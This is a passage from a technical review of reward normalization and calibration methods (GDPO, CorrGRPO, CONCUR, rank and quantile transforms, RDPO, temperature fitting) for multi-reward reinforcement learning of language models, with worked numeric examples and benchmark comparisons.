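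GDPO adds little when one source scores each prompt, because it reduces to GRPO followed by whitening over the batch, which divides every category's advantages by the same number. When routes activate different numbers of rewards, GDPO can create an imbalance between categories. The sum of four normalized rewards has a standard deviation of 2 if they are uncorrelated and 4 if they always agree. A category with four rewards could therefore get two to four times the weight per prompt of a category with one, and batch whitening would not correct this. Normalizing the totals again within each category, as ReCal does in its last step, would correct it.

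### Mixed results in later comparisons

Three later papers compared their own methods with both GRPO and GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call tools, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used seven rewards to train them to write code, and *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained them on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. The table gives average scores over each paper's benchmarks.

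| Paper | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Leng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 54.7 | 54.3 |
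| Leng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Leng and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | 55.3 | 53.9 |

GDPO is ahead by more than a point in two rows, behind by more than a point in one, and about even in the rest. Its advantage in NVIDIA's experiments therefore does not seem to generalize.

He and colleagues show that GDPO, like per-category normalization, magnifies the noise in a nearly mastered reward, which can then outweigh a reward the model is still learning. Suppose only one of four responses succeeds on the harder reward. Its normalized score on that reward is 1.73 (dividing by G in the standard deviation), and the others each get −0.58. If the successful response also scores 0.05 below average on the nearly mastered reward, another scores 0.05 above, and the other two are at the average, normalization turns those gaps into −1.41 and 1.41. The successful response then totals 0.32, less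 than the 0.84 of the response that scored above average on the nearly mastered reward.

Their remedy, SAW, weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, both computed over the batch. A reward loses weight when its scores bunch together near the top. Combined with GDPO, SAW raised average tool-calling accuracy by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. Like the domain weights of Dai and colleagues, SAW divides by a mean, so it depends on where zero falls on a source's scale. He and colleagues shift scores that can be negative so that the lowest possible score is about zero, but a preference reward model has no known lowest score.

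### When the weights change during training

Dividing by the deviation of a total also interferes with methods that adjust weights automatically. Girgis and colleagues let designers set a target, such as breaking a safety rule in at most 1% of attempts. The algorithm raises that rule's weight while violations exceed the target and lowers it while they are below the target.

If the algorithm adds the rewards before normalizing, each weight also affects the shared denominator σ_total, so changing one weight rescales every other reward. Suppose a task reward and a safety reward are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. With both weights at 1, each normalized score is multiplied by 0.71. The table shows the effect of raising the safety weight to 3.

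| Group | Add first: task | Add first: safety | Normalize first: task | Normalize first: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards vary | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the task reward varies | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Only the safety reward varies | – | 1 | – | 3 |

In the first row, tripling the safety weight raises the safety reward's multiplier by only a third and cuts the task reward's multiplier by more than half. In the last row, the weight has no effect because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Normalizing each reward first removes this coupling.

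Girgis and colleagues prove a general version, in which the effect of changing one weight includes a term that depends on the covariance between each reward and the total. They found that normalizing first made training more stable and kept closer to the targets in a simple grid world, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, but they concede that it does not exactly preserve the original objective. The normalized penalty for a violation depends on how many others are in the group. One violation among eight responses gets a penalty of 2.47, whereas four violations get 0.94 each.

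### Correlated rewards

The variance of a total depends on how its parts move together. For two rewards,

σ_total² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2 × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂

where ρ is their correlation. When rewards agree, the total varies more, so GRPO divides by a larger number. Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment useful, but object that the rewards with the largest scale control it. In their example, two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.98, but the third has such a large scale that its variance makes up 91% of the total's.

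CorrGRPO therefore divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. In the example, the sum is 5.39 and its root is 2.32, compared with GRPO's denominator of 3.94. Every advantage in the group becomes 1.7 times as large. CorrGRPO thus changes how much each group counts, but not the relative sizes of the advantages within it. The third reward, whose deviation is about nine times that of each of the others, dominates the ranking of responses as much as before.

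For the same reason, CorrGRPO does not solve the mismatch between categories. It divides a numerator in the source's own units by a denominator with no units, so the result keeps the source's scale. With a single reward, the only correlation is 1, and the method reduces to subtracting the mean. A routed mixture with one source per prompt would therefore get the same unequal weights as with Dr. GRPO.

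CorrGRPO still performs well where the same set of rewards applies to every prompt. On code, its average score was 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO's across the four model sizes, and 1.0 to 2.6 above GDPO's. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of tools, with one 0-or-1 reward for completing the task and another for resisting the attack. On InjecAgent, a separate test, the attack success rate was 8.8% to 13.9% with GRPO and 5.5% to 8.0% with CorrGRPO, depending on the model. On Agent Security Bench, a combined measure of usefulness and security rose by 3.3, 16.5 and 1.3 points. Since both rewards were already on the same scale, these gains cannot come from correcting a mismatch of units. The main comparisons include no run without division, so they do not show how much the correlations contribute.

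### Secondary rewards that outweigh the main one

CONCUR, from October 2026, addresses a problem that arises when one reward should take priority. In Leng and colleagues' mixture, each task has a primary reward, such as correctness in mathematics or the share of tests a program passes. A secondary reward favours short responses, and writing tasks have another from a preference reward model. A gate like the one in RDPO, a quantile-based method, limits the secondary rewards. If the primary score is below 0.5, a secondary score cannot exceed it, so a wrong mathematics answer gets 0 for length.

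The gate has no effect among responses that pass it. Suppose that eight mathematics answers are all correct, and that one is slightly long and scores 0.01 less than the other seven for length. The correctness rewards are all equal, so they contribute nothing to the total. The long answer is 0.00875 below the mean length score, and the standard deviation is 0.00354, so GDPO gives it a total of −2.47. In another group, suppose that four answers are correct, with full marks for length, and four are wrong. Each wrong answer gets −0.94 for correctness and −0.94 for length, a total of −1.87, which is a smaller penalty than the slightly long correct answer gets in the first group.

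GRPO does worse here because it also gives the long answer −2.47 but gives each wrong answer only −0.94. Halving the weight on length under GDPO changes the long answer's total to −1.24 and each wrong answer's to −1.40, so a trivial difference in length is still penalized nearly as much as a wrong answer.

CONCUR changes the normalized secondary scores as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, while enforcing two rules. A response with a higher primary score may not get a lower secondary score, and all responses with the maximum primary score must get the same secondary score. The calculation has two steps:

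1. Replace the secondary scores of all responses at the primary maximum with their average.
2. Sort the responses by primary score. Wherever neighbouring secondary scores are out of order, replace them with their average, and repeat until none are.

Suppose four pieces of writing meet 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the criteria and have normalized length scores of −1.3, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.7. The second and third scores are out of order, so both are replaced by their average, giving −1.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. In the group of eight correct answers, step 1 gives every answer the average, which is 0. This removes the 0.01 difference, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

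In a mathematics group with both right and wrong answers, the adjusted length scores equal the correctness scores multiplied by a factor c between 0 and 1. The length reward can then enlarge the group's advantages by up to a factor of two, but it cannot rank one correct answer above another. PAPO, ORPG and some other methods instead use the secondary reward to rank the correct responses and no others.

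### CONCUR's results and limits

Leng and colleagues trained three models for 300 steps with equal numbers of prompts from the four tasks and tested them on 15 benchmarks. The table compares GDPO with CONCUR-T, the default version.

| Model | Mathematics: GDPO | Mathematics: CONCUR-T | Writing: GDPO | Writing: CONCUR-T | All 15: GDPO | All 15: CONCUR-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 48.8 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
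| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 | 56.4 | 66.2 | 73.6 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.2 | 56.5 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

A simpler remedy is to drop the gated secondary rewards. With GDPO, this raised the mathematics score by more than seven points on every model but lowered the writing score by more than four. CONCUR-T kept most of the mathematics gain without the writing loss, and its overall average was higher on all three models. On OLMo-3-7B, however, dropping the secondary rewards gave better results in mathematics and code than CONCUR-T did.

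Leaving out GRPO's division was less effective. In the group of eight correct answers, it would shrink the long answer's penalty to −0.009, but larger differences in length among correct answers still count. The run without the division scored more than six points lower in mathematics than the run without secondary rewards, and more than three points lower overall than CONCUR-T.

The two rules helped different tasks. The rule about order alone raised the writing score by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on every model. It changed nothing in mathematics, because the gate already puts wrong answers last. Adding the rule about the maximum raised the mathematics score by at least 6.6 points, although it reduced the influence of mathematics on training. Near the end of training, mathematics supplied at least 24% of the batch's squared advantages under GDPO and at most 18% under CONCUR-T. A category's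 effective weight therefore poorly predicts its performance when much of that weight comes from trivial differences.

Part of CONCUR's gain in mathematics comes from giving brevity less priority. CONCUR removes the pressure on correct answers to be short, and the length scores of correct mathematics answers fell during training. The benchmarks measure accuracy, not brevity, so designers who value both equally might prefer the GDPO models.

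The writing results have a different weakness. The same judge supplied the primary reward in training and scored the benchmarks. Gains over GDPO were smaller when scored by a second judge, from another model family. By the second judge's scores, CONCUR still beat all seven competing methods on the two Qwen models, but it trailed five of them on OLMo-3-7B.

All the evidence comes from one mixture, in which four of the five secondary rewards were for length and none was for safety. The rule about order would also be risky with safety as the secondary reward. It has no tolerance, so if one response were even slightly more helpful, the safety score could not favour the other, however much safer it was. For harmful requests, safety would have to be the primary reward.

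## Replacing scores with ranks or quantiles

A rank transform keeps the order of the scores and discards the gaps between them. This removes differences in zero point, unit and shape, which is a stronger correction than whitening or group normalization can make. It also discards any information in the gaps, and that loss matters most for safety scores.

### Three transforms

The simplest version ranks the responses within a group. If the worst of G responses has rank 0 and the best has rank G − 1, the new score is

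2 × rank / (G − 1) − 1

which gives evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, use this formula for a reward that the model computes from its own gradients, because the scale of the raw values can vary widely between prompts.

The second version compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses. A response's *quantile* u is the share of reference responses that score no higher than it does. The third version converts the quantile into a *normal score*, Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A quantile of 0.5 becomes 0, a quantile of 0.84 becomes about 1, and a quantile of 0.16 becomes about −1.

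Ranks, quantiles and normal scores stay the same when a developer applies a strictly increasing function m to all of a source's scores, including the reference scores, because m preserves their order. Whitened scores stay the same only if m is linear. In the example with three categories, switching the safety classifier from probabilities to logits greatly raised the effective weight of harmful requests, but the switch would change nothing with ranks, quantiles or normal scores.

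The idea is older than its use in language models. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011), which describes a family of optimization algorithms, replaces raw scores with rank-based values to get this invariance and reports that the exact choice of values was not crucial. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) presents ranks and standardization as alternative ways to control the size of updates, but claims invariance under increasing transformations only for ranks.

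### Trivial gaps and hidden failures

Suppose a safety classifier gives four responses to one harmful request scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.10.

| Safety score | Standardized | Evenly spaced rank | Normal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.92 | 0.61 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | −1.73 | −1 | −1.15 |

(The standard deviation here divides by G, and the normal scores place the four responses at quantiles of 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.)

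Standardization treats the first three responses as about equally good. Ranking separates the responses that scored 0.90 and 0.92 by 1.33, twice the 0.67 between those that scored 0.10 and 0.90. It also gives the 0.90 response a negative advantage, so training makes a good refusal less likely because two others scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher.

The last response would still have a rank of −1 if it had scored 0.89 instead of 0.10. Standardization preserves only slightly more of that difference, because the standardized score would be −1.34 at 0.89 and can't go below −1.73 in a group of four, however low the raw score. Dividing by a spread for the whole category preserves the size of the difference. With the example's spread of 0.1, the response gets −6.1 for a score of 0.10 and −0.15 for 0.89.

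*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rank-based advantages for learned rewards on subjective tasks, including safety, on the grounds that a reward model's ordering is trustworthy but its absolute scores are arbitrary. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, but within one group, a gap of 0.80 is eighty times as large as a gap of 0.01 in any unit, and much less likely to be noise. A classifier's probability is still an imperfect measure of severity, because it expresses confidence that a response is safe, not how much harm an unsafe one would do.

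Rounding before ranking would remove the trivial differences. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the scores become 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and if tied responses share the average of their ranks, the values are 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and −1. Developers must know how large a difference is noise for that source, as they must when setting a minimum value for a category's spread.

### Ties and 0-or-1 rewards

Ranking needs a rule for ties. If eight solutions to a mathematics problem are all correct and the sorting program orders them arbitrarily, their ranks run from −1 to 1 and training rewards some over others at random. Averaging the ranks of tied responses gives all eight solutions a rank of 0.

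With averaged ranks, a 0-or-1 source gives

A = G / (G − 1) × (r − group mean)

so the method reduces to subtracting the mean, as Dr. GRPO does, and multiplying by a constant. Groups with 0-or-1 rewards then have a smaller spread than groups with continuous scores, especially when nearly every response succeeds or nearly every response fails. In the earlier example where 98% of responses to harmful requests pass a 0-or-1 classifier, group normalization gave those requests an effective weight of 6%. Averaged ranks would give them about 4%. Wen and colleagues standardize each group again after ranking, which would restore the 6%.

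*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for ranking within groups. It replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks from −2 to 2 and trains Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on preference reward models. When GPT-5 compared the two methods' responses at matching training steps, it preferred the largest rank-trained model's summaries 52% to 61% of the time and its chat responses 46% to 59% of the time. The ranked runs also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

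Part of this improvement may come from larger updates. With eight responses per prompt, the mean squared advantage is 1.7 times as large with these ranks as with standardized scores. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss and does not grow with the advantages, so it restrains the model trained on ranks less. Choi and colleagues link the larger gradients to faster learning and faster drift from the starting model. A fairer comparison would also multiply GRPO's advantages by about 1.3.

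Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, average tied ranks and use two rewards in strict order. The method first ranks responses by whether the answer is correct, then uses a model that grades the reasoning to order responses with the same verdict. A wrong answer therefore cannot outrank a correct one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks:

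| Method | Rewards | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Correctness | 37.4% |
| GOPO's ranks | Correctness | 36.0% |
| GOPO's ranks | Reasoning grade | 37.1% |
| GRPO, best of three weightings | Both | 39.5% |
| GDPO | Both | 37.6% |
| G3PO | Both | 42.1% |

These results come from a single random seed, but they suggest that the strict order helped more than the ranking itself. A similar order could put a safe-or-unsafe verdict first and helpfulness second. It would then depend heavily on the safety classifier, because one false alarm would place a safe response below every response judged safe. When all the verdicts agree, tiny differences in helpfulness scores would also get full weight, which is the problem CONCUR addresses.

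### Calibrating against the starting model

Ranks within a group say nothing about whether the group as a whole is good. Quantiles against a fixed reference do, and the usual reference is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, gave an early and detailed account of this method:

1. Before training, sample 100 responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them.
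2. During training, replace each new score with the share of those responses that it beats, counting a tie as half.
3. Apply a further transformation if desired, then train with PPO and a KL penalty as usual.

The new score estimates the probability that the source would score a response higher than one from the starting model. If there are no ties, the starting model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every source, with a standard deviation of 0.29. At the start of training, effective weights would therefore match the shares of prompts, as they do under per-category normalization.

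Calibration also makes the KL penalty have the same effect for every reward source. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the ideal model's win rate against the starting model and its KL divergence from it don't depend on the reward model or the starting model. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, for example, the ideal model wins 90% of comparisons at a divergence of 1.3, whether the source is a safety classifier or a preference reward model.

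This balance holds exactly only at the start. If a category improves until all its responses beat 95% of the reference responses, the spread of its scores falls to about 0.014, a twentieth of the original value. This is a problem if the reference responses were poor. For example, if the starting model complied with a harmful request in all 100 samples, a half-hearted refusal would score 1, and a good refusal could score no higher.

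Balashankar and colleagues trained separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so no run combined the two objectives. Calibration gave a better trade-off between win rate and drift than the alternatives on both tasks and matched them on summarization. It performed about as well as GRPO, which suggests that with a single source it helps about as much as group normalization.

They also used the third step to make harmlessness training concentrate on the worst responses. For an attacker who samples several responses and keeps the most harmful, they transform the quantile u into

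−e^(−10u)

With this transform, moving from a quantile of 0 to 0.1 gains 0.63 points, while moving from 0.9 to 1 gains less than 0.0001. Against an attacker with four samples, it raised the win rate by up to 5% over the best competing method. The transform restores the emphasis on bad responses but doesn't recover how bad they are, because it still ranks them relative to the starting model's responses. It also reduces the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.29 to 0.20. If developers applied it only to harmful requests in the three-category mixture, those requests would start with an effective weight of 23% instead of 30%.

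### Quantiles without online sampling

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the even spread of quantiles to train on responses collected in advance. Taking logarithms in the formula for the ideal model gives

β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) = u − β log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their method, QRPO, adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, one response at a time. With raw scores, Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses, and a few rare high scores dominate it. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles make the answer exact:

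Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

This value is the same for every prompt and source if the scores are continuous. Matrenok and colleagues point out that developers can then compare values of β across domains, whatever the original reward scale.

Sources with only a few possible scores need a different calculation of Z, and their quantiles depend heavily on how ties are counted. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 2% of the time. QRPO counts ties in full, so a wrong answer has a quantile of 0.98 and a correct one 1.00. InfAlign counts ties as half, which gives 0.49 and 0.99. The gap between wrong and correct answers is therefore 25 times as large under InfAlign's rule, at 0.50 instead of 0.02.

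The number of reference responses limits precision. With 100, there is a 95% chance that every estimated quantile for a prompt is within 0.14 of its true value. With 10, that margin grows to 0.43. QRPO's experiments used 1 to 20. A few were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model, because most of those training responses beat the starting model's responses. More references helped when the starting model wrote the training responses.

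*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, applies QRPO to prompts routed to two reward sources. A classifier sorts the prompts by whether they are ideologically controversial. A preference reward model scores responses to 380,537 standard prompts, while a language-model judge rates responses to 72,698 controversial ones from 1 to 9 for adherence to a charter based on Swiss constitutional values. QRPO replaces each score with its quantile among the scores of ten responses from the starting model, which puts both sources on a scale from 0 to 1.

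For each standard prompt, the developers chose one response that beat all ten references and another from below their 20th percentile. The quantiles used in training were therefore nearly binary, mostly 1 or close to 0. QRPO performed about as well as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses, on the 8-billion-parameter model and better on the 70-billion one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a common scale, and the two sets of prompts belonged to separate alignment stages. The successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), aligns the model to the charter with written feedback from a judge, so that stage has no score to calibrate.

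### How RDPO keeps part of the gaps

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, describe a compromise between ranks and raw gaps that Meituan used to train LongCat-Flash. The method, RDPO, processes each reward separately within a group:

1. Sort the scores and compute each gap between neighbours as log(1 + difference / (c × IQR)). IQR is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of that reward over the batch, and c is a constant.
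2. Divide the gaps by their total and use them to space the responses along the quantile scale.
3. Convert these quantiles to normal scores.

For the four safety scores above, with c × IQR = 0.1, the gap of 0.80 gets 92% of the available range and each gap of 0.01 gets 4%, whereas ranking gives each of the three gaps 33%. If the quantiles run from 1/8 to 7/8, the normal scores are −1.15 for the unsafe response and 0.90, 1.02 and 1.15 for the others. A smaller c would bring the spacing closer to that of plain ranks, and a larger c would bring it closer to the raw gaps.

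Keeping part of the gaps between scores loses the full invariance of ranks. Changing a source's unit still has no effect, because the IQR changes with it, but switching from probabilities to logits changes the result. The four values also average 0.48 instead of 0. RDPO's final whitening subtracts the mean of the whole batch, which may not remove an individual prompt's offset.

The next stage deals with correlated rewards. Mathematics and code each use a correctness reward and a length reward, instruction following uses a constraint checker and rubrics, and writing uses length, rubrics and a preference reward model. RDPO keeps a running estimate Σ of the covariances between rewards. For each response, it takes the submatrix of Σ for the rewards active on that route and multiplies the vector of normal scores by the submatrix's inverse square root. This makes the rewards approximately uncorrelated,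 each with a variance of 1. RDPO then adds them up.

For two rewards with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the total is simply

(A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ)

With two rewards, as on three of RDPO's four routes, the divisor is the same for every response on the route, so it changes the route's weight but not the ranking of responses. With three rewards, the correlations can also change the ranking. The total of n rewards has a standard deviation of √n, however strongly they agree. This removes part of the imbalance that GDPO creates between routes, although a writing prompt, which has three rewards, still gets 1.22 times the weight of a prompt with two.

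### RDPO's efficiency measure and diagnostics

To compare ways of combining rewards, Bai and colleagues define an "effective information efficiency" with two factors. The first measures how equally the rewards contribute:

(σ₁ + … + σₙ)² / (n × (σ₁² + … + σₙ²))

The first factor equals 1 when all the standard deviations are equal. For the earlier medical question, with standard deviations of 0.1 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, it is 0.55, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two rewards. The second factor is n divided by the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. For two rewards it is 1 / (1 + |ρ|), so a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 gives 0.67.

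GDPO scores 1 on the first factor, so only correlation between the rewards lowers its efficiency. RDPO had higher overall efficiency than GDPO throughout training, but this mostly shows that the decorrelation worked. Efficiency is also a doubtful target for safety, because it falls when helpfulness and safety are negatively correlated, even if the two really do conflict, and when the weights are deliberately unequal. For example, weights of 3 and 1 on standardized rewards would lower the first factor to 0.8.

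Within each group, "domination" is the largest share of the total absolute advantage that any one response receives, and "participation" measures how evenly the responses share it. RDPO's normalization lowered domination and raised participation on all four routes. In the safety example, domination falls from 50% under standardization to 27%, because the unsafe response gets a smaller share of the update. This is useful if the outlier is a quirk of the reward model, but if it is the only dangerous response in the group, it should probably get a large share.

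The effect is stronger for 0-or-1 rewards. If the ends of the quantile scale are symmetric around zero, one failure among eight responses gets an advantage of the same size as each of the seven successes, whereas GDPO gives the failure an advantage seven times as large as that of each success.

### RDPO's results

Bai and colleagues first tested RDPO and its two components on a smaller model from the same family. They tested each component separately by adding it to GDPO.

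| Method | IFEval | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard: hard | Arena-Hard: creative | FullStackBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.6 | 59.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 55.6 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 60.2 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 55.9 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 55.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Quantile step only | 81.7 | 59.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 56.2 | 85.4 | 77.8 |
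| Decorrelation only | 81.3 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 56.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| RDPO | 83.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 56.9 | 85.4 | 78.5 |

RDPO beat GDPO on six of the seven benchmarks. The clearest gain was five points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and each component alone produced more than half of it. Most of the other gains were under two points. On creative writing, the exception, every method scored below the starting model, and RDPO scored lowest, 8.6 points below it. Each component alone beat GDPO there, so the combination's poor result is hard to explain.

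The pattern changed on LongCat-Flash itself, where creative writing was among the largest gains.

| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| GuideBench | 87.8 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| SOP-Maze | 37.8 | 34.8 | 38.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| GPQA | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| MATH500 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
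| Arena-Hard: creative | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| Arena-Hard: hard | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| FullStackBench | 65.1 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| MBPP+ | 78.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

RDPO scored higher than GRPO on twelve of the fourteen benchmarks and lower on GPQA (scientific knowledge) and FullStackBench (coding). It scored lower than the starting model on GuideBench, AIME 2024 and HumanEval+.

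The large run has no GDPO arm, so the gains over GRPO could come from normalizing each reward separately, which GDPO also does. This is plausible because Bai and colleagues rescaled the preference reward model's wide range of raw scores to run from 0 to 1, which probably left a small spread within each group. GRPO's sum would then have given this reward little influence on writing, whereas GDPO or RDPO would have given it a full share. The largest gains were on the writing and Arena-Hard tests, where such a reward should help most.

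The mixture also had no safety category, and none of these benchmarks measures refusals, so the results don't show whether reducing the influence of a lone bad response would weaken safety training.

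## Calibrating margins so that score differences mean the same thing

Converting scores to ranks discards the gaps between them. Whitening and per-category normalization keep the gaps but only equalize their typical size. A normalized margin of 1 might therefore separate a good answer from a useless one in one category and two almost identical refusals in another. Margin calibration adjusts each source's scores so that a margin of 1 means the same thing in every category. Usually, the margin is calibrated to match the preference rate given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so people should prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time at a margin of 1.

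Preference reward models are trained towards this target, but their margins can miss it on new data, for example because long training has made them too wide. Safety classifiers, checkers and rubric judges are usually not trained towards it.

### Fitting a temperature for each source

The simplest correction divides all of a source's scores by one positive number T, the *temperature*:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((r_A − r_B) / T)

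Developers can fit it as follows:

1. Collect pairs of responses to prompts in one category, leaving out any pairs that trained the source, and ask people which response they prefer.
2. Score both responses and compute the margin.
3. Choose the T that minimizes the average of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice people made.
4. Check the predictions on pairs from other prompts.
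5. During reinforcement learning, divide the source's scores by T.

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) follows the first four steps with 11,026 pairs for fitting and 11,535 for testing.

Suppose people prefer the higher-scoring open-ended answer 62% of the time when the margin is 1, 73% when it is 2 and 88% when it is 4. The raw scores predict 73%, 88% and 98%, so the reward model is overconfident. A temperature of 2 makes all three predictions correct. If the same procedure gives 0.05 for the safety classifier and 0.4 for the mathematics checker, the example with three categories becomes:

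| Category | Spread before | T | Spread after | Preference rate at a margin of one spread | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 88% | 46% |
| Open-ended requests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 38% |
| Mathematics | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 73% | 15% |

Per-category normalization would have given 30%, 50% and 20%. Harmful requests get more weight here because people agree more about which response is better.

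Calibration also handles a nearly solved category better. In the earlier case of good refusals that differ only in wording, a temperature of 0.05 works like a minimum spread of 0.05, so it does not magnify the small differences in score. A margin equal to the actual spread of those scores corresponds to a preference rate of only 55%. Dividing by each group's standard deviation afterwards would undo the calibration, so the algorithm should only subtract the group mean.

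Some methods fit more than one parameter. *WildReward* (2026) fits Platt scaling, sigmoid(a × margin + b), on half the data and tests it on the other half. If the order of the two responses is arbitrary, b should be zero, because swapping them must turn a probability p into 1 − p. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also describes isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed win rates. It can follow any rising curve, but it gives all scores on the same step the same value, so the differences between those responses are lost in training.

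The usual test of a fit is expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes it by grouping pairs with similar predicted probabilities and averaging the gap between the predicted and observed rates. If half the pairs have a predicted rate of 90% but an observed rate of 80%, and the rest match exactly, the error is 0.05. When each pair appears in both orders, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an error of zero, even though its predictions don't distinguish better responses from worse ones. The log loss from step 3 detects this failure.

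Calibration should be tested directly, because a reward model's accuracy does not fully predict it. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration of reward models correlated strongly but imperfectly with their benchmark accuracy. Mixing objectives may also make calibration harder. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly less well calibrated than one trained on helpfulness data alone.

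### Subtracting the score of a reference response

A temperature fixes the unit but leaves the arbitrary constant that preference data allow for each prompt. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes it:

centred score = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

On every prompt, a centred score of zero now means the response is as good as the reference. If the reward source is calibrated, the sigmoid of the centred score is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference.

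Centring alone has no effect when the algorithm already subtracts the group's mean, and it doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty. It matters when a nonlinear transformation follows, or when a rule compares scores across prompts.

Centring can harm comparisons across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it lowered the quality of responses selected from a pool. A likely reason is that a mediocre answer to a hard prompt scores well when the references are poor. The responses that centring added to the selection had average human ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those it removed. Using six references from a small Qwen model lowered the selection's average rating by 0.03 to 0.09 points more than using a mixed set of twelve. Fitting separate weights for the reference average and the centred score did not clearly improve on raw scores.

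### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation of the centred score from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response "good" if people would prefer it to the reference, so by the Bradley–Terry formula

P(good) = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The trained model should produce the responses that the starting model would give if someone kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are then proportional to π_ref(y) × P(good). An exponent of 1/β on P(good) makes the selection stricter or looser. The ideal model under a KL penalty, derived earlier, is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(u / β) for a reward u. The two expressions match if

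u = log P(good) = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The slope of this function is 1 − P(good), so further gains count for less as a response becomes more likely to be good.

| Centred score | P(good) | Transformed reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.05 | 0.05 |

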